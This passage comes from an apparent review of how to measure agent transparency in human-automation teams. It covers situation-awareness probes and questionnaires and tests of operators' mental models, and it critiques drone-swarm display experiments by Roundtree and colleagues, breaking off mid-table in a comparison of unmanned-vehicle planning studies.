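Performance is much better evidence when researchers change only the display. They should keep the agent, its mistakes and the task the same, and give operators equivalent training.

A fair comparison also needs enough people, because a trial with ten operators could easily miss a small to medium effect on accuracy. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, another study of choosing between unmanned vehicles, reports that 73 participants who each used both displays would give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

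The way people and agents combine their answers should also stay the same. Berger and colleagues calculated that having people and the AI answer separately, with a second person settling any disagreement, would make accuracy about 4.5 points higher than giving people the AI's advice directly. This gain would require no improvement to any display. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, identify 24 factors that affect how well people and AI work together, many of which influence one another. Random assignment deals with differences between operators, but it cannot show whether the result would hold with a different agent or workflow.

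A controlled experiment can show that a display helps certain operators make better decisions with a certain agent. If d′ also rises, the operators have become better at telling the agent's right advice from its wrong advice, which comes closer to measuring transparency than accuracy alone does. But they may have improved without learning anything about the agent. For example, a clearer map might help them work out the best plan themselves and reject any recommendation that differs from it.

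To check whether a new display helps because of what it shows about the agent, researchers can also have people work alone with the old and new displays, hiding everything about the agent. Suppose the new display raises team accuracy from 80% to 88%. If it also raises the accuracy of people working alone from 70% to 78%, another improvement, such as a clearer map, could explain most of the team's gain. If their accuracy stays at 70%, the team's gain probably comes from what the display shows about the agent.

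Operators who perform well may still be following a simple rule that they do not understand. On the fuller display in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, a missing weather symbol could reveal that the program had overlooked something. Participants might have learned to reject any plan with a missing symbol, so the researchers made this rule fail some of the time by including missions in which the program made a mistake but still recommended the right vehicle. This makes it harder to perform well without understanding, but asking participants is the surest way to find out whether they knew why a mistake mattered.

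## Measuring what the operator understands

Transparency is meant to help the operator understand the agent, but none of the three usual factors measures understanding directly, and many researchers don't test it separately. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 transparency experiments and found that only nine measured situation awareness, which is the closest measure of understanding in most of this literature.

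Operators need to know what the agent is doing now and to have a mental model, a general idea of how it works. The National Academies committee expects real-time displays to help mainly with current awareness. In fast-moving work, it expects explanations mostly to improve mental models for later use. Researchers test awareness by asking people about the current situation, and mental models by asking them to predict or explain what the agent does.

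### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), from 1988, tests awareness in the middle of a task:

1. The researchers work out what the operator needs to know and write questions, called probes, that have checkable answers.
2. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the simulation freezes and the screen goes blank.
3. The operator answers the probes from memory.
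4. The researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation, which then resumes.

For the ship's autopilot that loses its satellite signal, the probes might be:

| Level | Probe | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the autopilot using to work out the ship's position? | Speed and heading |
| Comprehension | What does that mean for the position on the screen? | It is an estimate, and its error tends to grow |
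| Projection | If nobody steps in, where could the ship be in an hour? | Off course, though the screen may show it on course |

The choice of probes limits how informative a SAGAT score can be. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once, with automation that could take over any of them. A transparent display showed the workload thresholds that triggered the automation, and an opaque one omitted them. The paper's example probes cover the current pattern of warning lights (perception), the tasks automated in the previous round (comprehension), and the seconds left until the next request for a workload rating (projection).

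None of these example probes tests whether aviators knew why the automation took over a task, which the transparent display was designed to show. The comprehension probe mostly tests memory. The workload requests came every 30 seconds, so an aviator with a good sense of time could answer the projection probe without knowing what the automation would do next.

Blanking the screen also favours operators with better general memory. An operator who sensibly relies on the display for fuel levels instead of memorising them will get a question about fuel wrong. After a freeze or two, operators may start memorising whatever they expect to be asked. Researchers can limit this by varying the questions, and they can check whether the freezes disrupt the task by running some trials without freezes.

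Despite these problems, SAGAT has the best evidence of reliability and validity among the 38 tools identified in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier systematic reviews. The review found limited evidence for most of the tools. Probing techniques as a group had the most evidence, but they were awkward to use.

### Asking while the task continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions the operator without freezing the task. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers with the display in view. The delay before accepting indicates workload, since busy operators take longer. The time from hearing the question to answering it correctly indicates awareness, on the theory that people who already know the answer, or know where to find it, respond faster.

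Letting operators see the display while they answer suits the way they work, because it doesn't penalise them for not memorising what is on the screen. But it makes awareness hard to separate from usability. A crew member who has never thought about where the ship's position comes from, but finds the right line in two seconds, gets the same score as one who has been monitoring the source. Asking about something the display does not state, such as whether the autopilot would notice a sideways current, makes searching less useful.

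SPAM can also change what it measures. A question about the source of the ship's position may prompt the crew to check it and discover the fault. Because response times are counted only for correct answers, someone who quickly gets three questions out of ten right can look more aware than someone who slowly gets nine right. Researchers should therefore report accuracy as well.

### Rating oneself afterwards

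The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators fill in after the task. In the common ten-item version they give ratings from 1 to 7. Three items cover the demand the situation placed on their attention, four cover the supply of attention they had available, and three cover their understanding. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

where each term is the sum of its items, so scores run from −14 to 46.

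SART is easy to administer and does not interrupt the task, but operators cannot report what they failed to notice. A crew that reached port safely may also overestimate afterwards how much it understood.

Under this formula, a less demanding screen can also raise the score without improving understanding. Suppose a crew member's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply, which gives 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. If the designers remove the line about the source of the ship's position, demand might fall to 8, which would raise the score to 27.

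Salmon and colleagues point out in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* that SAGAT and SART are based on different models of situation awareness. SAGAT follows Endsley's three levels, while SART treats the demands on a person's attention as part of awareness itself. Two studies that both report "situation awareness" may therefore have measured different things.

### When probes and ratings disagree

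In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved SAGAT scores but made no difference to SART scores. The experiment, reported by Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, tested an agent that helps a helicopter crew plan and carry out multi-vehicle missions and adjusts its help to the crew's workload. The transparent version added symbols for the agent's reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty.

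Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself. Another possible explanation is that changes in the ratings cancelled out in the formula. If the extra symbols raised both understanding and demand by three points, the SART score would stay the same even if every rating were accurate. Reporting the three parts of the score separately would help distinguish these explanations.

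Vogl and colleagues reported the parts of SART and SAGAT separately. Averaged over the two ways of handing tasks to the automation, self-rated understanding was 4.34 out of 7 with the opaque display and 4.38 with the transparent one. No part of SART differed significantly between displays, but the SAGAT scores did. Comprehension was higher with the opaque display (0.78 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1). Vogl and colleagues write that the opaque display also improved projection, but the averages they report are higher with the transparent display (0.63 against 0.29).

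The aviators' ratings of their own understanding stayed flat while some of their probe scores rose and others fell, and rising demand cannot explain this difference. However, the probe scores do not support the conclusion that the transparent display helped the aviators foresee what the automation would do.

Self-ratings do sometimes change with the display. In another experiment in the review, nuclear control room operators had higher SART scores when the automation announced which equipment had failed and why. A higher SART score alone cannot show whether the operators understood more or only felt better informed.

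### Testing the operator's model of the agent

An operator can answer every question about the current situation and still not know how the agent makes decisions. There are four main ways to test the operator's mental model. People can pass all four tests without knowing the reasons for the agent's decisions, though some tests are easier to pass this way than others. The examples below use the planner that always picks the plan that gets a vehicle to the target soonest.

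| Test | Example | How to pass without knowing the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which plan will it recommend? | Learn a pattern that usually gives the same answer |
| Predict failure | On which of these missions will it choose badly? | Remember where it went wrong before |
| Explain the behaviour | Why did it recommend Plan A? | Repeat the text on the display |
| Transfer to a new case | Which plan will it pick if a headwind slows the nearest vehicle? | Work out the best plan and assume the agent agrees |

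In forward simulation, a person predicts the agent's output. In counterfactual simulation, as *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes it, the person changes one input so that the agent gives a different output. The same paper notes that a person's predictions may match either the agent or the simplified model that generates the explanations. Operators can therefore learn the explanation well and still be wrong about the agent, so researchers should include cases where the simplified model and the agent give different outputs.

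Prediction scores also need a baseline. If the planner recommends Plan A on 80% of missions, an operator who always answers "Plan A" scores 80%. A simple correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which gives that operator 0, and gives 1 to someone who is always right.

Tests of failure prediction matter most for safety. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of systems that answer questions about pictures, describes a useful mental model as one that closely matches what the system can do. But people can learn where an agent fails without learning why. A crew may know that the autopilot is unreliable in harbours and take over every time, without knowing that reflections from large metal structures interfere with its radar. They would pass a test on harbours but would not expect the same problem at an offshore wind farm, which also has large metal structures.

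Asking the crew for an explanation would reveal this gap, unless they had memorised a sentence from the manual about reflections. Judging operators by their explanations can also underrate those who know how an agent behaves but cannot put it into words.

Transfer tests are the hardest to pass by accident, provided the new case separates the planner's true reason from other plausible ones. For example, if a planner picks the vehicle that will arrive first, and that has always been the nearest one, operators who think it picks the nearest vehicle will predict its choices correctly until a headwind slows that vehicle down. Researchers can also identify operators who simply work out the best plan by adding a mission in which the vehicle that would arrive first has a broken sensor. An operator who knows that the planner ignores sensors will predict that it still recommends that vehicle.

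### Predicting without knowing why

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well 200 people could predict a simulated AI's classifications with how well they could explain them. Participants saw wavy lines that the AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight over the part that supposedly determined the class. The real rule was that a peak in the decisive part meant one class and a valley meant the other. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, then described the pattern they thought the AI used. The task was abstract so that nobody could use prior knowledge.

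Each participant saw highlights of only one quality level. In the group with the best highlights, the highlight fully covered the decisive part. In the other three, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. The groups correctly predicted 69%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the AI's decisions, respectively, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Of those 23, only 12 (52%) named the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Two of the other 28 participants (7%) named the rule. Good prediction was therefore evidence of knowing the rule, but 11 of the 23 good predictors did not name it. Baer and colleagues caution that an abstract pattern is hard to describe in a few sentences, so some of those 11 may have known more than they wrote.

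Operators like these could supervise an agent well while conditions stayed the same. It would take a transfer test to determine whether they could handle a new kind of case, because their predictions and descriptions are not enough to tell.

### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate their understanding of how everyday devices and natural phenomena work, an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated their understanding, had to explain how the things worked, and then lowered their ratings. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts or procedures. One suggested cause is that people who can name a system's main parts assume they know how the parts work together.

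Many AI explanations make this mistake more likely because they list the factors behind a decision without showing how those factors combine. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. Coloured cells showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. One group of 107 worked alone online, and another of 40 had a moderator present.

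| After this stage | Online group | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Predicting the AI's answers in eight cases | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group got 2.66 of the eight cases right and the moderated group got 2.85. Guessing would give 1.86. Corrected for guessing, the scores are only 0.13 and 0.16.

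People lowered their self-ratings after seeing their test results, but not after just taking the test. To make self-ratings more accurate, a researcher therefore needs to give people their quiz results as well as the quiz. After writing an explanation, the moderated group significantly lowered its ratings, but the online group, which spent about four minutes less writing, did not.

The final drop may exaggerate the illusion, because seeing a poor result may discourage people as well as inform them. The test was also hard, since most questions asked people to choose among five ranges of risk. Still, scores so close to guessing do not fit the earlier ratings well, because a rating of 4 was supposed to mean that a person understood the relative importance of the different facts.

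In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 40% of participants who saw 70% correct highlights and 37% of those who saw 55% correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Nobody in either group correctly predicted more than 75% of its decisions. With fully correct highlights, people's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (r = 0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero, so ratings were least informative when the explanations were misleading.

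New studies still often measure perceived understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visual explanations of AI systems with and without a written explanation from a language model. The written explanations raised perceived understanding (β = 0.35) and perceived trust (β = 0.26). The online participants in Chromik and colleagues' study also felt that they understood more after seeing explanations, but then got two thirds of the test cases wrong.

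### From good scores to comprehension

Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not guarantee comprehension, since more than half of Baer and colleagues' best group could not predict the AI reliably. Accuracy was also about the same whether 55% or 70% of the highlight was in the right place, so a designer could raise a faithfulness score considerably without operators learning anything more.

Of the components of usability, workload has the most plausible link to comprehension. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. High workload is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but an acceptable workload score is a poor measure of what operators know. Vogl and colleagues' aviators gave almost identical NASA-TLX ratings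 to the opaque and transparent displays (61.4 and 61.0), although their projection scores were more than twice as high with the transparent one.

Performance is better evidence of understanding, but not good enough to replace a test. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Many people will therefore perform well with poor awareness, or poorly with good awareness. The crew that takes over in every harbour, for example, would have a perfect record until it reached the wind farm.

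Operators can misunderstand the agent even when all three scores are good, as with the lost satellite signal, and even when the explanation is accurate. A clear and faithful note about radar reflections would not help a crew prepare for the wind farm if they never connected it to anything outside the harbour.

Researchers can better measure what operators understand by pairing each score with a test of knowledge. Combining a faithfulness test with transfer cases shows whether people can use an accurate explanation. Combining usability ratings with questions about the agent helps distinguish displays that are easy to use because they are clear from those that are easy because they omit information. When operators reject a bad recommendation, asking them what was wrong with it helps separate those who understood the error from those who were lucky or following a rule of thumb. Researchers should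 ask only after the decision, and preferably on a random selection of trials, so that the question does not make operators more wary.

Evaluators can also ask operators how confident they are in each answer. An operator who is 90% confident but right half the time is more dangerous than one who is right just as often but knows how little they understand, yet both would get the same average comprehension score.

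A study needs a comparison group to show how much the interface improves operators' understanding, because operators also learn by watching the agent. If operators correctly predict 75% of the agent's actions in new cases after training with explanations, and a similar group predicts 70% after the same training without them, the explanations account for only about five percentage points.

Comprehension scores can also go out of date. The National Academies committee expects that keeping people's mental models accurate will become harder as AI systems learn and change. An operator who passed a transfer test in March may still expect the agent's old behaviour after an update in April, so researchers need to repeat the test whenever the agent changes in a way that affects its decisions.

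## An experiment that measured all three factors

Roundtree and colleagues measured explainability, usability and performance in one experiment that compared two displays for supervising drone collectives. Neither display was better on all three factors, so which one counts as more transparent depends on how researchers combine the measurements. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2020 and in the journal *Swarm Intelligence* in 2021.

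### The task and the displays

Each operator supervised four collectives of 200 simulated drones, which searched an urban area of about two square kilometres. A collective had to find the best site within 500 metres of its base, move the base there, then repeat this from the new position. The sites had values between 67 and 100 and appeared on the map as the drones discovered them.

The drones chose a site much as honeybees choose a new nest. Those that had inspected a site flew back to the base and tried to recruit others to it. When 30% of a collective favoured the same site, the collective committed to it, and at 50% it moved there. The drones could do all of this alone, but the operator could intervene with three commands. "Investigate" sent ten undecided drones to a site, "abandon" made a collective ignore a site, and "decide" made it move immediately to any site that already had 30%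 support.

The individual display showed all 800 drones on the map, coloured according to whether they were undecided, favoured a site or had committed to one. The abstract display replaced the drones with a box for each collective. The box had four quadrants, one for each drone state, and a quadrant grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site had a green half for its value and a blue half for its support. On both displays, operators could open pop-up windows with the exact numbers.

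Of the 61 participants, 33 used the individual display at Oregon State University and 28 used the abstract display at Vanderbilt University. The researchers excluded five people from the first group, four because of software failures and one because of inconsistent methods, which left 28 for each display. After practising, each participant did an easy half, with the best sites close to the bases, and a hard half, with the best sites far away. About once a minute, participants also had to answer one of twelve questions about the situation. The analysis covered each participant's first twelve decisions, or 336 for each display.

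### Four questions and their measurements

Roundtree and colleagues split the question of which display was more transparent into four:

1. How does the display affect operators with different abilities?
2. Does it help them comprehend the collectives? (This question stood for explainability.)
3. Which display is more usable?
4. With which display does the team perform better?

They left out trust. For each question they chose several measurements and listed the transparency factors that each one related to. The main ones were:

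| Measurement | Explainability | Usability | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site abandoned | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Repeated abandon commands | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Clicks that open a site's window | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Screen clutter | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Value of the chosen site | | ✓ | |
| Correct answers to the questions | | | ✓ |
| Best site chosen | | | ✓ |
| Decision time | | | ✓ |

Some of these choices are surprising. The value of the chosen site is a result of the team's work but counts towards usability, not performance. Correct answers count towards performance and understanding but not explainability, even though the explainability question was whether operators comprehended the collectives. Explainability therefore depends mostly on measurements of clicks and abandon commands. These all count towards usability too, so both factors get worse if operators abandon good sites.

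Clutter is the share of the screen that something covers:

clutter = 100 × (fixed panels + bases + sites + drones + open windows) / area of the screen

Based on the pixel sizes in the preprint, all 800 drones together covered about 2.5% of the screen and a single site's window covered 1.6%, so two open windows added more clutter than all the drones. While operators answered questions, clutter averaged 30.1% on the individual display and 31.4% on the abstract one. Since the abstract display had no drones, its operators must have had two or three more windows open on average.

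The formula treats all covered area alike, so a window in an empty corner counts for more than hundreds of moving dots around the site the operator is trying to read. Roundtree and colleagues also calculated a local version, which included only items inside a circle extending 500 metres from whatever the question was about. They had no record of where the windows were and assumed that windows never overlapped anything, so some circles came out as 177% covered. They also did not know the screen size for the abstract display, so they used the other display's dimensions for both.

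### Results

| Measurement | Individual display | Abstract display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.3% | 89.9% | p < 0.001 |
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% | p < 0.001 |
| Decision time | 4.32 min | 3.97 min | p = 0.03 |
| Value of the chosen site | 90.3 | 92.1 | Not significant |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 62.1 | 57.1 | No significant difference reported |
| Clutter while answering | 30.1% | 31.4% | p < 0.001 |
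| Best site abandoned | 32.4% | 43.6% | Not significant |
| Repeated abandon commands | 1.2% | 2.7% | Not significant |

The abstract display did better on the first five rows and worse on the last three. Its largest advantage was on perception questions, such as which collectives were investigating a certain site. Correct answers to these questions rose from 58.6% to 91.7%. The gain was smaller for projection (65.5% to 89.9%) and smallest for comprehension (72.3% to 88.4%).

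Roundtree and colleagues made eight predictions in favour of the abstract display and judged that the results supported four of them. These four concerned situation awareness and workload, operators of differing ability, frustration, and team performance. They counted the frustration prediction as supported even though they had predicted significantly less frustration and reported no significant difference. The two predictions about comprehension and the two about usability failed. One of each failed partly because a higher share of best sites was abandoned, although that difference was not significant.

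They called the usability results inconclusive, since each display had some advantages. Even so, they concluded that the abstract display was more transparent, because the teams performed better with it and operators of differing ability did about equally well. Neither reason depends on the measurements of explainability or usability.

### What the operator added

Roundtree and colleagues also ran the task without an operator. The drones alone chose the best site 73.7% of the time in the simulations for the individual display and 74.6% in those for the abstract one. Since no one was using either display, the similar figures suggest that the problems were about equally hard in the two evaluations. Operators raised these figures by about 1 percentage point with the individual display and 14 with the abstract one.

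Splitting the decisions by difficulty makes these gains somewhat larger. With the individual display, operators beat the simulation by about 4 points on both easy and hard decisions. With the abstract display, they beat it by about 18 points on easy decisions and 17 on hard ones. The overall gains are smaller, probably because easy decisions carried more weight in the simulations' overall average. Operators contributed far more with the abstract display on either calculation. They may have contributed nothing with the individual display, since gains of 1 to 4 points could easily be due to chance.

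The preprint nonetheless describes the 1-point gain as highly significant. The statistical test ranks all the results from lowest to highest. Each operator result was a single decision, scored 0 or 100, while each simulation result was a percentage for a whole run, and the median run scored 70. Three quarters of the operators' decisions scored 100 and so ranked above most of the runs, even though the two averages were almost the same.

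The comparisons between displays have a milder problem. They treat the 672 decisions as independent, although each operator made twelve of them, and someone who is slow on one decision will probably be slow on the next. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest. The difference in correct choices is large enough that it would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but the 21-second difference in decision time might not.

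### Misreadings in the preprint

Several passages in the preprint interpret a number the wrong way round, and correcting them changes what the experiment shows.

The first concerns workload, which the preprint breaks down by the points that each of six subscales contributed to the total. Performance contributed 10.7 points with the individual display and 5.1 with the abstract one, and Roundtree and colleagues took this to mean that people using the individual display thought they had done better. But that subscale runs from good to poor, so a high number means that operators were less pleased with their results or gave those results more weight. On a separate scale, operators rated their ability to choose the best site lower with the individual display (5.25 out of 7) than with the abstract one (5.54), which also suggests that they did not think they had done better with the individual display.

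The abstract display's lower workload score came entirely from this subscale, which reflects how operators felt about their results. Without it, the totals are 51.5 for the individual display and 52.0 for the abstract one. The abstract display doesn't seem to have made the work any lighter, and mental demand was significantly higher with it (23.6 points versus 19.3).

Another misreading concerns SART, the situation awareness questionnaire. One person using the individual display scored −1, which the preprint calls unexpected because it would require low understanding and a supply of attention greater than the demand. But a SART score is negative only when demand is greater than supply and understanding combined. For example, an operator who rated understanding at 2, demand at 6 and supply at 3 would score −1. Someone overwhelmed by 800 moving drones might well answer this way, and their response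 would be useful to a designer.

The preprint's discussion also reverses the signs of some correlations. With the individual display, people who opened or closed more site windows in the 15 seconds before a question answered more accurately (r = 0.17 overall and 0.37 for comprehension), but the preprint attributes better answers to fewer clicks. The companion study describes this relationship correctly. The preprint also says that longer decisions were more successful overall with both displays, and attributes this to the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy. In fact, longer decisions were less successful (r = −0.27 and −0.11). The same was true of the simulations, where nobody could have been hurrying (r = −0.53 and −0.57), probably because hard problems take longer and go wrong more often.

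These passages come from the preprint and may not appear in the journal article. Roundtree and colleagues still conclude in the journal article's abstract that the abstract display was more transparent.

### Were the two groups comparable?

The researchers did not assign people to displays at random. Each university tested one display, using its own software and monitors. The results for the abstract display came from an earlier evaluation that Roundtree and colleagues reanalysed. Any difference between the sites could therefore have contributed to the results.

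Users of the abstract display scored slightly lower on a test of spatial reasoning (10.9 out of 24, compared with 12.4) and rated their video-game skills lower (3.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6), so these abilities cannot explain why they did better.

Practice might explain some of the difference between the two universities. According to the companion study, people at Vanderbilt used three versions of the drones' decision software, the first two in random order. Some of them had therefore completed a whole trial with another version before the trial analyzed here, whereas people at Oregon State always started with that trial.

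The displays differed in their icons as well as in whether they showed the drones. Both displays labelled collectives with Roman numerals and sites with ordinary numbers, but the individual display drew collectives and sites alike as rectangles with the label in the middle. Roundtree and colleagues report that operators of that display frequently confused the two. Some of the 25-point gap in correct answers may therefore come from a labelling fault that a designer could fix while still showing the drones.

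The claim about operators of differing ability is weaker still. Spatial reasoning correlated weakly with correct answers on the individual display (r = 0.17) and not at all on the abstract one. But at least half of the people using the abstract display got 11 or more of the 12 questions right, leaving little room for ability to matter. Easier questions would have had the same effect. People who spent more time on computers also answered comprehension questions slightly better with the abstract display (r = 0.21), so ability still mattered somewhat. Similar results across operators are a good sign only when the results are good, since a display that nobody understood would also produce similar results.

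### What the measurements captured

Clicks were a weak measure of what operators knew. The number of left-clicks on collectives did not correlate with correct answers on either display. Clicks on site windows correlated with correct answers only on the individual display, and the strongest of these correlations, 0.37, would account for only about 14% of the variation. Roundtree and colleagues accept that such correlations do not necessarily reveal comprehension, and recommend eye tracking.

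The researchers had no eye tracker, so they used the distance between an operator's clicks and the subject of the question as a sign of where the operator was attending. While hearing a question, people using the abstract display clicked 851 pixels away on average, compared with 758 for the individual display. The researchers considered longer distances worse because they take more time and effort to cover. But the distances were similar in the 15 seconds before each question, when operators did not yet know its subject (821 pixels for the abstract display and 767 for the individual one), so most of the measurement probably reflects where people happened to be working.

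Click counts are a poor guide even to how many commands operators gave. People using the abstract display made an average of 186 left-clicks on sites, compared with 98 for people using the individual display. (The preprint reports no significant difference, which is hard to believe with 28 people in each group and medians of 202 and 83.) Since clicking on a site is part of giving a command, Roundtree and colleagues suggested that operators using the abstract display might have given more commands because they trusted the collectives less or misunderstood them. But by the companion study's counts, they gave slightly fewer, about 2.4 per decision compared with 2.6. The researchers also had not measured trust, so they could not check the first explanation.

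The questions are better evidence, but they mostly tested whether operators could find information. Operators could see the display while they answered, and 16 of the 24 questions used across two trials relied on information in the pop-up windows. An operator with the right window open could often read off the answer. Typical questions were which collective had majority support for a site, or whether support for a site would decrease. Operators could answer these without knowing why the drones preferred one site to another, which is the kind of reasoning an explanation is supposed to convey.

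The share of best sites abandoned has a different weakness. Some sites were within range of several collectives, and operators had instructions to stop two collectives from moving to the same one. An operator might sensibly tell one collective to abandon the best site so that another could have it, but this would count as a mistake. This may partly explain why people using the abstract display abandoned the best site more often but also chose it more often.

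### Changing how the drones decide

In the companion study, Roundtree and colleagues asked whether the better display would still be better if the drones worked differently. They compared two decision models using results from the same 56 people. In the first model, which produced all the results above, the collectives could reach a decision by themselves. In the second, the drones searched for and assessed sites but could not build a consensus, so the operator had to gather support for a site and make the final choice.

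| | Collectives can decide: individual display | Collectives can decide: abstract display | Operator must decide: individual display | Operator must decide: abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 65.3% | **89.9%** | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Perception | 58.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% | **94.1%** |
| Projection | 65.5% | **89.9%** | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Workload | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | **50.6** |
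| Best site abandoned | 32.4% | 43.6% | **18.6%** | 21.0% |
| Repeated abandon commands | **1.2%** | 2.7% | 6.9% | 6.5% |

Bold marks the best result in each row. Each of the four combinations did best in at least one row, and Roundtree and colleagues concluded that no single combination provided the best transparency.

The abstract display kept its large advantage in correct answers under both models, which makes that result more convincing. The decision model had more mixed effects. When operators had to make the decisions, they were better at perceiving what the collectives were doing but worse at predicting it. They also had much more to do, giving 8.7 investigate commands per decision instead of 2.1 with the individual display, and 4.7 instead of 1.8 with the abstract display. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that perception improved because operators had to direct the collectives' behaviour.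 Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone did the trial with this model last, but it cannot explain why prediction got worse, because practice should have raised those scores too.

The same screen can therefore support good predictions with one agent and poorer ones with another. On the abstract display, correct predictions fell by 13 points when the only planned change was how the drones made decisions.

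The companion preprint also seems to have a scale backwards. At the end, participants ranked the models by how well they had understood the collectives, with 1 as the best rank. On both displays, the model in which operators had to decide got the better average rank (1.21 against 1.79 on the individual display), but the text says that understanding was best with the other model. Participants' ratings after each trial agree with the ranks. With the individual display, they rated their understanding at 5.93 out of 7 when they had to make the decisions and 4.89 when the collectives could decide. People may find it easier to follow decisions they make themselves.

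### Combining the measurements

The first study reached a single verdict despite conflicting results. Six of its measurements show how much that verdict depends on the method of combining them. Three favour the abstract display (correct answers, best site chosen and decision time), and the other three favour the individual display (best site abandoned, repeated abandon commands and clutter).

If each measurement counts once, the result is a tie, three against three.

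When the measurements are grouped by factor, as in the preprint's own lists, the individual display does better on two of the three factors. Both explainability measurements and all three usability measurements favour it, while the performance measurements favour the abstract display by three to one. This grouping helps the individual display because two measurements, best site abandoned and repeated abandon commands, each count twice.

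If only the statistically significant differences count, the abstract display wins by three to one, with clutter as the exception.

None of these methods is obviously unreasonable, and a researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could reach any verdict. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the method and the weight of each measurement before collecting the data. The weights should depend on what the display is for. For a routine search, choosing the best site quickly may be nearly all that matters. If the operator is there to catch the drones' mistakes, how well the operator can predict what they will do next should count for much more.

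Teams using the abstract display chose the best site more often and took less time, so they did better on the direct measurements of performance however a researcher weighs accuracy against speed. This is a fairly strong reason to prefer that display for this task, although the lack of random assignment weakens it. There is less support for calling the display more transparent, because performance would have to outweigh two other factors on which the display did no better.

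The experiment measured explainability and usability poorly, so it was fair to give the click and clutter results little weight. But that leaves only one of the three factors measured well, so the conclusion should be about performance and situation awareness.

The companion study handled its conflicting results better by reporting them without naming a winner. Designers lose little, because they can still see from the separate results what to change. For example, operators' heavy use of pop-up windows led Bhagat Smith and colleagues to redesign the icons. Right-clicks to open site windows then seem to have fallen by around 70%, from 82 to about 22 to 25 over the whole trial. This adjusts the later figure of about 12, which seems to be an average for half the trial, while the 82 seems to cover both halves.

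## What changes when an interface shows more

Roundtree and colleagues compared displays that differed in several ways at once. In most experiments on disclosure, researchers keep the agent and the missions the same and add information to the display one step at a time. At each step they record how well and how fast operators decide, and ask them about workload, usability and trust. Some also test situation awareness.

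All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed built up disclosure in this way. Because the kind and amount of information change together, good and poor results are equally hard to interpret. If operators do worse once a display adds projections, the projections may have misled them, or they may have had too much to read.

Testing every combination of reasons, projections and uncertainty would separate these explanations. Each can be on or off, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 displays. The effect of projections is the average difference between the four displays that have them and the four that don't. To see how much the amount of text matters, researchers could add a display with the same number of extra words about something irrelevant, such as the vehicles' service history.

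### Two experiments on planning for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues gave each participant eight missions at each of three disclosure levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent recommended the wrong plan because it lacked information that the operator had, such as new instructions from the commander. Showing the agent's reasons could help because operators could see that those reasons left out the new instructions.

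Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the plainest one. The other figures in this table follow from those:

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Correct decisions overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Operators with the plainest display scored only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have got by accepting every recommendation. The fuller displays made them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just warier, since d′, calculated from these averages, rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 and then 2.1. Adding reasons significantly improved both acceptances and rejections, while adding uncertainty significantly improved only rejections. Each participant saw just three wrong recommendations per level,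 so the 14-point gain from uncertainty amounts to about two extra errors caught for every five participants.

A follow-up experiment used a similar task but a different screen, with most of the information about the agent in a separate area below the map. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) report that people made better decisions with fuller displays, as in the first experiment, but made them more slowly. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the simplest of the three displays in the follow-up already showed the agent's reasons. The second added projections, and the third also added uncertainty.

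| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
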